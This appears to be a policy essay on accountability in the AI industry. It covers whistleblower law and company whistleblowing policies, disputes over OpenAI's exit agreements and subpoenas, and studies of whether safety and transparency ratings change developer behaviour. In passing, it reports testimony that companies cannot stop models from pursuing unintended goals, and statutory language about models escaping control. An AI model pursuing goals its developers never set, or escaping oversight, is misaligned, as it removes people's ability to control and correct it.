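Even where the law forbids retaliation, it is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, within weeks of her objecting to a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that this is a warning to everyone still at the company. OpenAI's account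 may be true, but colleagues who can't tell may still decide to keep quiet.

### Severe danger without a broken law

Older whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that someone has broken the law. California's general statute, for example, does not cover an employee who reports a serious danger that no law forbids, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Such laws are poorly suited to AI. Suppose a researcher finds that a new model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and managers decide to release it anyway. If no law limits that ability, the researcher has no violation to report, and the statute would not protect them from being fired for raising the concern.

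Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) made this complaint in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They added that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. TIME reported that eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who signed by name.

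The signatories asked companies to accept four principles. The AI Safety Index's 0-to-10 scores for whistleblowing policies show that companies have adopted parts of them, though the scores match the principles only approximately.

| Principle in the letter | Closest item in the 2026 index | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreements that bar criticism about risks, and no loss of vested pay for it | Exceptions to nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
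| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body | Anonymous reporting that lets investigators reply | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freedom to raise concerns openly, with trade secrets protected | Protection for reports to outside safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| No retaliation for going public after other processes fail | Protection for disclosure to the media | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

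The institute gave no points where it found no information, so a zero can again mean that a company disclosed nothing. OpenAI, for example, told the institute that it accepts anonymous reports and has technical measures to protect the people who make them. Google's scores have the opposite weakness because they rest partly on survey answers about a policy that Google doesn't publish. Outsiders therefore cannot read its promise to protect staff who talk to the press.

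It's hard to know how much of this the letter achieved. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, a month after the letter appeared. But OpenAI's exit agreements had already caused a scandal that spring, and either the letter or the scandal could have prompted the change.

### The securities complaint

Whistleblowers can sometimes get around the gap in the law by finding a law that the company's conduct does break. In 2024, one or more anonymous OpenAI insiders tried this by complaining to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The SEC has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* dates their letter to the SEC's chair to 1 July.

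The whistleblowers' lawyers alleged four violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). They said that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said that staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret and give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it tell past and current staff about their rights.

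The complaint was about who may speak to the government, so the SEC could have upheld all of it without deciding whether any model was dangerous. Senator Grassley took up the complaint in a letter of 1 August, asking OpenAI whether it had removed the restrictive terms, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and how many employees had asked for permission to talk to federal authorities. The last number would have helped to show whether the consent rule had stopped anyone or whether staff had never asked.

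### Resignations in public

By autumn 2026, some insiders were speaking under their own names. Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, published a statement on X in early September. On 5 October he told the New York City Council that leading companies do not know how to keep AI systems from pursuing goals their developers never gave them, and called the companies "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to the Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026).

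David Robinson left OpenAI at about the same time. Robinson had led transparency work on the company's safety team and so had inside knowledge of the kind of document that scorecards grade. The Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports on Robinson's essay for The Atlantic, which said that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and called for safeguards like those of the nuclear industry. The KSL news report *'Gambling with our lives'* describes other AI employees who have publicly quit over safety.

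People who give up a well-paid job to issue a warning probably believe it. A resignation is therefore good evidence of what an informed person thinks, but weaker evidence about the company than a document would be. Anyone can compare a leaked test result with the published system card, whereas a judgement that companies are reckless depends on how much risk one thinks acceptable. Many colleagues with similar information have stayed, although their salaries and shares give them a reason to. Coxon's testimony is harder to dismiss as a quarrel with one employer because it draws on experience at two.

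### What the law now protects

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, closes part of the gap in whistleblower protection. Any employee may report a violation of the act, including a false statement about a company's safety framework, to the authorities. "Covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. If a covered employee shows in court that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and inform their directors every quarter.

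The protection for reports of danger covers only catastrophic risks, which must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, and that a researcher can rarely calculate such numbers for a new kind of risk.

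The act also leaves out many people who might see the danger. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes, although AI companies often hire contractors to attack and evaluate their models.

Eligibility for legal protection can matter a great deal. Suppose 100 people who work for a company know that its new model is very dangerous, and each has a 1 per cent chance of telling the authorities, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If only 20 of them have legal protection and the rest are too frightened to speak, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent.

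The state's penalty for retaliation is also small. It can fine a company up to $10,000, which is 0.002 per cent of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large" under SB 53. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a reported danger if the company has broken no law. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It gives them no right to tell a journalist, so a protected report may never reach customers, investors or recruits.

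European law covers more people. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the EU's Whistleblowing Directive to violations of the act. The Directive protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees. It also protects people who go public under some conditions, such as when the public is in imminent danger. But the report must concern an infringement, so dangers that the AI Act does not address are not covered.

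The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a developer send documents anonymously, in any EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The Commission launched it at the end of November 2025, but the Directive's protection against retaliation did not automatically cover reports under the AI Act until 2 August 2026 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Some member states may be late in applying that protection, according to the online guide artificialintelligenceact.eu.

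The United States has no federal equivalent. Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would let workers report AI security flaws and violations to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double the lost pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support. But the bill had not moved since it went to committee the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

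### What companies promise their own staff

Where no law covers them, insiders depend on company policy. The AI Safety Index scores these policies on 29 items drawn mostly from international standards. Anthropic averages 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI gets 1.0, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5 each, and DeepSeek and Z.ai 0. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a full policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders, has campaigned for all the companies to do so. Published policies would let employees check their position with a lawyer before telling anyone at work that they have a concern.

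The policies are strongest on how to make a report and weakest on what happens afterwards. No company got any points for measuring whether its system works, having outsiders certify it, or watching for retaliation after an investigation ends. A company could therefore score fairly well even if nobody trusts its reporting channel enough to use it.

In its answers to the institute's 16 survey questions on whistleblowing, OpenAI says its investigators can look into senior management and hire outside experts without approval. It promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and give an update within 30. But from a list of concerns that its policy might explicitly cover, OpenAI did not select misleading statements about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators or the public. This omission is important because an insider may be the only person who knows that an official report isn't truthful.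 On a similar item in the index, OpenAI scored 2 out of 10, while Anthropic, Google and Meta each scored 10.

OpenAI also chose the answer that it "broadly" protects disclosures to external parties, which in the survey included journalists. But its explanatory note mentions only government agencies that enforce laws, and elsewhere the company acknowledges that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures. An employee who relied on the survey answer when deciding whether to talk to a reporter could make a serious mistake.

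Meta told the institute that it was developing a channel for reports about catastrophic risk. The non-disparagement agreement that counted against it in the index was with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta argued that she had violated the agreement, which she signed when she left. An emergency arbitration ruling then barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta may well have been within its contractual rights, and the dispute isn't about the safety of its models, but an AI researcher at Meta considering speaking out can see that the company is willing to enforce such agreements.

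### Pressure on outside critics

Insiders often need outside groups to help them understand or publicise what they know, and companies can pressure these groups too. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had delivered one to his home and that it demanded private messages about SB 53, a bill Encode had co-sponsored. Tyler Johnston, who runs the small watchdog group The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked which journalists and former employees the group had talked to about the company's restructuring.

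Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said publicly that the company was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. Encode and The Midas Project both denied that Musk funded them. A company facing a lawsuit can legitimately look for hidden coordination between its opponents. But Kwon's explanation is weaker for The Midas Project, which had taken no part in the case, and it does little to explain why OpenAI wanted messages about a state bill.

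Whatever OpenAI intended, a demand for a watchdog's contacts threatens the anonymity of its sources, and a small nonprofit has to pay lawyers to respond. The subpoena also put pressure on a group led by one of OpenAI's graders, since Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder and president, is one of the seven reviewers for the AI Safety Index. OpenAI could reasonably ask whether she can grade it impartially, though her marks are only part of an average.

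### Partial, mistaken and dangerous disclosures

Leaks have serious weaknesses as evidence. Leakers choose which documents to pass on, so a reporter may receive a memo objecting to a release but not the reply to it. Former employees may own shares in a rival or be in a dispute over their dismissal. The company may be unable to defend itself without revealing more confidential information.

An allegation of retaliation can also fail in court. Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google in the UK, told an employment tribunal that the company had made her redundant because she reported a manager's behaviour. She was evidently right to report it, since Google had dismissed the manager for gross misconduct, but a judge did not accept that Google had punished her for doing so and rejected all three of her claims.

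Some information should stay secret. A full account of how a model failed a biological weapons test could help someone build such a weapon, and a description of weak security could help a thief steal the model. The letter's signatories partly agreed. They accepted that companies may protect trade secrets and that, once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it before going public.

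In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the letter after leaving OpenAI, separates trade secrets, which a rival could use to copy a system, from the much larger set of things a company treats as confidential. That larger set includes internal discussions and information about safety systems that give no competitive advantage. An employee could usually reveal that managers had cut a test short without revealing anything about how the model works. Disclosure is harder when the public can't judge the danger without the technical details, and in those cases a regulator with its own experts is a better first audience than a newspaper.

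## Do companies change when they are rated?

Companies sometimes improve after a bad rating, mostly when the change is cheap and affects exactly what the rater measured. It is harder to show that the rating caused the improvement, because the company may have planned it already or may be reacting to a lawsuit or a new law. The best studies address this by comparing rated companies with similar unrated ones. AI safety ratings are too new, and cover too few companies, for such a study. The strongest evidence comes from ratings of large American firms' environmental records.

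### Ratings of pollution and charity

From the early 1990s, KLD Research & Analytics, an American rating agency, graded large companies on their social and environmental records, mainly for investors who wanted to avoid the worst. It later rated many more firms. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, treated this expansion as a natural experiment, in which outside events sort companies into groups much as a researcher would. The firms had not asked to be rated, so if the newly rated ones then changed more than others did, the rating is a likely reason.

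Suppose, for example, that newly rated firms with poor grades cut their toxic emissions from 100 tons to 85, while similar unrated firms go from 100 to 95. The unrated firms' 5-ton cut is roughly what would have happened without the rating, so the comparison attributes 10 tons of the rated firms' 15-ton cut to the rating.

Chatterji and Toffel followed nearly 600 US firms and found that those with poor ratings later improved more than the rest. Most of the effect came from firms in highly regulated industries and firms that had cheap improvements available. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) reported in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* that newly rated firms with a poor grade tended to cut emissions more than unrated peers or firms with a better grade.

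Some of the available improvements were very cheap. Sharkey and Bromley list examples from reports to the US Environmental Protection Agency. One electrical equipment firm reduced its copper emissions by cutting wire more accurately, and an electronics firm emitted less lead after it began replacing a solder bath every 24 months instead of every 18. Changes like these can save a company money, and a bad rating may simply have prompted managers to look for them.

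Firms had no control over KLD's expansion, but they did influence their grades, which weakens the natural experiment. A firm with a poor grade has more room to improve, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more normal one whether or not anyone publishes a rating. Comparing rated firms with unrated ones reduces this problem but does not remove it. The emissions figures also do not show which audience the firms were worried about.

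The result is only moderately encouraging for AI. If poor ratings work best in highly regulated industries, companies may be responding partly to the chance that a regulator will act on the same information, and AI developers still face few binding rules. The cheap improvements available to them are also mostly documents, which reflect danger less directly than lead emissions do.

Ratings may also affect unrated companies. Sharkey and Bromley found that firms often had lower emissions when KLD rated more of their peers, and in highly regulated industries this extended to unrated firms. Those firms might copy their competitors, learn from the ones with good grades, or cut emissions early because they expect to be rated next. This evidence is weaker than Chatterji and Toffel's because groups with many rated firms probably also differ from other groups in ways besides ratings. But it suggests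 that comparisons with unrated firms can understate a rating's effect. In the invented example, if the unrated firms cut two of their five tons because of their rated competitors, the true effect on rated firms would be 12 tons.

A good rating can lead a company to do less of what earned it. Lewis and Carlos (2022), in *Avoiding the Appearance of Virtue*, studied KLD's early ratings of charitable giving. KLD rated a company as generous if it gave at least 1.5 per cent of its pre-tax profits to charity, and hoped that the others would then give more. According to the two researchers' summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?*, the others did not respond, and those rated generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from an average of above 2 per cent of profits to about 1.5 per cent.

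Lewis and Carlos suspect that the label embarrassed managers. The dominant business view at the time was that a company should maximise shareholders' returns, and a reputation for generosity suggested that it was giving their money away. Managers may also have disliked the extra scrutiny that comes with praise. Analysts and institutional investors eventually penalised companies with favourable ratings. The gap between the two groups had lasted for many years before the ratings began, so the fall was probably not a return to normal after a few unusually generous years.

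Companies may also have cut their giving because they had just learned how little they needed to give, since the average fell to almost exactly the level that KLD required for a "generous" rating. Both explanations apply to AI. A developer at the top of a safety ranking might worry that investors will see it as slow, or might notice how far ahead of its rivals it is and relax. Carlos is more hopeful about the long run, telling BYU Marriott, the business school where both researchers work, that a rating that fails at first may look different "a couple of decades later".

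These findings do not settle the question even for ordinary companies. In *ESG Ratings Management*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia call it an open question whether firms care about environmental, social and governance ratings, and note that the ratings often disagree. A company that gets a good grade from one agency and a bad one from another has little reason to change. AI developers are sometimes in the same position. For example, scorecards differ on whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher.

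### A ranking of technology companies

Ranking Digital Rights, a research and advocacy programme, grades some of the world's largest technology and telecommunications companies on their privacy and free expression policies. It is more like the AI scorecards than KLD is, because it relies heavily on what companies publish and is meant for the public as well as investors.

Lauren Kogen, a communication scholar, studied the 2018 edition, which ranked 26 companies. She read the programme's internal documents and interviewed people involved, including representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She concluded that the ranking had clear influence and that indexes can be useful resources for social movements. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes her study as a unique demonstration of an index's impact.

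Interviews can show how a ranking works inside a company, which emissions figures cannot, but they are less reliable for measuring how much it achieves. Staff who agree to talk about a ranking are probably the ones who take it most seriously, and there were no unranked companies for comparison. By 2025 Ranking Digital Rights was itself reporting stagnation. The companies may have made the easy changes first and then stopped, or the ranking may have become familiar enough to ignore. Either would limit how much an annual AI scorecard could achieve after its first few editions.

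### Gender Shades

The best-known test of public naming in AI began with an audit called Gender Shades. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All three did much worse on women with darker skin. Megvii's system, Face++, misclassified 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men and 34.5 per cent of darker-skinned women, according to *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of such audits.

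*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. The new audit also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first had not named.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit (%) | August 2018 (%) | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5 | 4.1 | −30.4 |
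| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | −19.3 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | −17.7 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 | Unknown |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 | Unknown |

The paper's abstract gives these falls as a "17.7% - 30.4% reduction in error", but the figures are percentage points. The reductions were much larger relative to the original error rates. Megvii's error rate on darker-skinned women fell by about 88 per cent and IBM's by about half.

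Amazon and Kairos should be treated with caution as a control group for whether naming made the difference, mainly because the first audit did not measure them, which left two empty cells in the table. They may have improved just as fast from a worse start. Companies were also not assigned to the two groups at random, and with only five companies, differences in money or staff could explain much of the result. IBM's error rate in 2018 was closer to that of Kairos than to Microsoft's.

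Other details make it more likely that the audit had an effect. The companies improved most on the group for which the audit had embarrassed them most, and they did so quickly. Amazon later provided something close to the missing measurement. It released an updated system after the 2019 paper named it. *Saving Face* (2020) then found a gap of 0.5 percentage points between the groups for whom Amazon's gender classification worked best and worst, compared with 19.1 points for Clarifai, another company in the test. This evidence is weaker if Amazon was already planning the update.

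*Saving Face* also found that the improvement was narrow. Amazon and Microsoft had small gaps on gender classification, the task for which auditors had publicly criticised them, but the companies in the test had large gaps on other tasks. Fixing only what an auditor measures is still an improvement, but the company's new score is no longer strong evidence about the rest of the product. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, Raji and Buolamwini (2023) still wrote that "we struggle to understand the real-world impact of these audits".

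### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The longest series of ratings of AI developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in October 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, on which people build many products. The index gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information the company makes public, from the energy used in training to how it enforces its usage policy. The index does not measure safety, though several of the 100 items concern risks and safeguards.

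The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.7 in the latest edition, from December 2025. The table shows the nine companies rated in both of the last two editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
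| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |

(Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, give two different 2025 scores for both Anthropic and Meta. The ones in the table are those that fit the published average.)

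#### The rise in 2024

The rise from 37 to 58 in the second edition may partly reflect a change in procedure, although the indicators and the standard for earning a point stayed the same. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked 19 companies to submit reports addressing every indicator, and 14 agreed. The researchers then published the reports, which could include previously undisclosed information.

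Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that these disclosures added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of its 21-point rise. AI21 Labs published its first model card, for Jurassic-2, and Writer disclosed the computing power and energy its model had required and the resulting carbon emissions. All eight companies rated in both editions improved, by 19 points on average, though OpenAI gained only one point.

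The evidence of cause and effect is clearer for this index than for most ratings, because the new information appeared in reports that companies wrote for the index or in documents they updated during the rating process. The companies might have published some of it anyway, but probably not all of it within the same few months.

The evidence that a public score shamed companies into openness is weaker. Bommasani and colleagues borrowed a comparison from *Actionable Auditing* and checked whether companies rated in the first edition scored higher than newcomers. The six newcomers averaged 57.5, only about a point less than the other eight. If a poor score in 2023 had been the main motive, the gap should have been larger. Two things could have narrowed it: newcomers could have read the first edition and prepared, and four of the six released their models openly, which usually goes with higher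 scores. Still, the simplest explanation is that companies answered because somebody asked them detailed questions and offered to publish the answers.

Some points were also easy to earn. The average for disclosure about data labour, the people paid to create or label training data, rose from 17 to 50 per cent, largely because several developers stated that they used no outside data labour. Access to the training data itself fell from 20 to 7 per cent. Some companies told the researchers they feared legal exposure over their data. Others didn't have the information, or would have needed lawyers, engineers and executives to agree on its release. Several companies said they took part because their customers wanted to know how transparent their products were.

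Selection could also explain part of the higher average. Cohere and Inflection, both rated in 2023, declined to take part in 2024. Inflection had been among the lowest scorers, so its departure raised the average without any company disclosing more.

#### The fall in 2025

The drop of 17 points in 2025 is even harder to interpret, because only nine of the index's 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and 36 were adapted from old ones. Many became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several of its model's abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for after the initial training.

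The mix of companies also changed. Four developers were new to the index, with DeepSeek scoring 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The nine companies in the table averaged 55.3 in 2024 and 49.2 in 2025, a fall of about 6 points. Most of the headline fall therefore came from comparing different sets of companies.

Part of that 6-point fall comes from a change in who gathered the evidence. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled their 2025 reports from public sources. Reports compiled this way scored about half as high as those the companies wrote. Part of that gap probably reflects real secrecy, since the companies that didn't write reports also did somewhat worse on indicators that anyone can check, such as whether the model's weights are available. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years,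 the average fell by only 2 points, from 56 to 54. Five of the seven scored lower, but gains by IBM and Writer offset most of the decline.

Falling participation is clearer evidence that the index was losing influence over companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 per cent a year earlier. One company that declined said it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third argued that such transparency was not appropriate for companies that serve businesses, although IBM, which serves businesses, got the highest score in the history of the index. Microsoft, which had taken part in 2024, declined in 2025 and received no score. xAI also submitted no report, but the researchers rated it anyway because of its importance.

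The best evidence of a real decline is specific information that a company published one year and withheld the next. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its energy and carbon figures and the size of its training data. Meta still named the type of chip it used, but no longer said how many. It also published no technical report for Llama 4, whereas its report on Llama 2 had described the kinds of behaviour the model was meant to avoid.

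The question stayed the same in these cases, so stricter marking can't explain them. But too few indicators went unchanged to show how common such reversals were. The cases also tend to involve new models. Being open about one model doesn't commit a company to being open about the next, and secrecy may have become more valuable in the meantime. Anthropic's explanation for 27 indicators was that the information was proprietary. Google withheld information on 30 and sometimes gave more specific reasons, such as the risk that computing power figures would help competitors infer its methods.

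#### Avoiding the bottom without seeking the top

The large American developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ended up with similar scores, between 31 and 46. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If that is right, a ranking can get its worst performers to improve to a respectable level but no further.

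The pattern fits this idea but could have arisen without it. Large developers have the staff to write detailed usage policies, which raises their scores, but they also lose points for keeping valuable information about data and computing power secret. Together these would put a company in the middle of the ranking even if it ignored the ranking. Meta also fits the idea poorly. It ranked first in the 2023 edition, but by 2025 it had the lowest score of the six companies rated in all three editions, which does not suggest that it cared much about its position.

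The type of customer a company sells to seems to explain more. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points in 2025, the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged 22.5. A business that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask how the model was made. Most chatbot users don't. This pattern goes against Grant and Keohane's expectation that firms with consumer brands would feel the most reputational pressure. Thirteen companies are too few to settle the question, and the three highest-scoring companies all wrote their own reports, which helped their scores. Still, IBM advertises trust as a reason to buy its models, so a high score also helps its marketing.

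The 2025 edition prompted some disclosures. Companies could respond to a draft of their results, and those that did clarified or corrected many of their answers. Final scores were on average 9.7 points higher than draft scores. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their model weights from theft. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues had found no information on this from 11 of 16 companies. The two groups of companies only partly overlap, but Wan and colleagues attribute some of the difference to new disclosures made for the index.

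Companies may also be shifting their disclosures to private channels. Partnership on AI warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. The nonprofit examined how 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release and found uneven progress. It drew on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Customers and recruits cannot act on information that only regulators see, so a company could become more open with officials while its public score falls.

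### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has appeared four times. On its scale, 2.0 is a C and 1.0 a D.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
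| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

Four of the six companies in the first edition have since raised their scores. OpenAI gained the most, almost a full grade, and overtook Google DeepMind in the second edition. Meta's score doubled, taking it from an F to a D+. Z.ai and xAI ended slightly lower than they began, though xAI had improved by about half a point before losing all of it. The average for the six companies rose from 1.25 to 1.74 over the first three editions, then slipped to 1.63.

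Anthropic's score rose half a point between the first two editions of the index and has hardly moved since. This timing does not fit very well with the argument that ratings raised standards more at companies that care about their reputations than at others. Between the same two editions, the institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33, and it has since raised it to 37. Anthropic may have made its easy improvements early, but a change in the marking would produce the same pattern.

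The panel has also changed. Yi Zeng, one of the 2026 reviewers, was not on it in 2024. Because reviewers set their own weights, a stricter group can lower everyone's grade even if the companies haven't changed. Seven of the eight companies rated in both December 2025 and July 2026 scored lower the second time, with Meta the only exception. Most of the industry may have become less careful, or the reviewers may have become stricter, possibly with good reason, since a precaution that was adequate for the models of 2024 may not be adequate for more capable ones.

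xAI's latest fall came after the reports about Grok's sexual images and the company's failure to answer the institute's survey. The reports concern the company's conduct. The unanswered survey mainly deprived the reviewers of information, so the drop in score probably exaggerates any drop in care.

Other pressures changed during these 19 months. California's SB 53 and parts of the EU's AI Act began to apply to large developers, and both require them to document how they manage serious risks. A company that wrote a better safety framework to satisfy the law would earn a higher grade for it, even if the index had no influence on the decision. There is no good comparison group for separating the laws' effect from the index's, because the institute grades nearly all the companies that build the most capable models. For the same reason, a flat score doesn't show that the index has failed, since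 the company might have done worse without it.

More specific records would make it easier to tell whether ratings change what companies do. The Foundation Model Transparency Index notes which facts a company disclosed during the rating process, which helps identify changes that the index probably prompted. The AI Safety Index recommends particular improvements to each company, and researchers could track whether the company makes them. If a company adopted its recommendations within a few months, while rivals with the same gaps but no such advice did nothing, it would be reasonable to give the index some of the credit. Mistral's first grade from the index, in July 2026, is also a very small version of KLD's expansion. Researchers could compare Mistral's practices over the next few years with those of Cohere, a developer of similar standing that the index does not grade, although a difference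 between two companies would prove little.

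## When has public criticism made an AI company change course?

The clearest case is from May 2024, when OpenAI released former staff from their exit agreements six days after a news report about the agreements. In most other well-known cases, a regulator, a new law or an existing plan could explain the change about as well as criticism could. There is no public evidence that criticism caused OpenAI's training pauses in 2026.

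### How to judge a case

Five facts matter in each case: what became public, how quickly the company changed course, what reason it gave, what else could explain the change, and whether the change lasted.

A quick response to criticism is less likely to be a coincidence. Suppose a company was going to fix its contracts within the next year anyway, with every day equally likely. The chance that it would do so within six days of a news story is 6/365, or 1.6 per cent. If it had already started work and would have finished within two months, the chance rises to 6/60, or 10 per cent. An earlier plan therefore weakens the evidence that publicity caused the change but does not eliminate it.

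The company's own explanation for the change deserves less weight. Admitting that it gave way invites more pressure, so a company has a reason to play down its critics' influence, though one that needs a regulator's approval may want to appear responsive.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that could be worth millions of dollars. People who leave a company normally keep their vested equity, which is the portion they have worked long enough to earn. On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign an exit agreement that barred them from criticising the company for life. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to a passage from Piper's report quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

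Sam Altman apologised on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Vox published a second report on 22 May, based on leaked company documents. Under one termination letter, staff had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that some departing staff had only a week to decide, and that Altman, Jason Kwon and another executive had signed documents containing such provisions. Business Insider reported that the document Altman signed dated from April 2023 and set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity. His signature makes the denial harder to accept, but it doesn't prove that he knew about the provisions, since executives do sign long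 documents without reading every clause.

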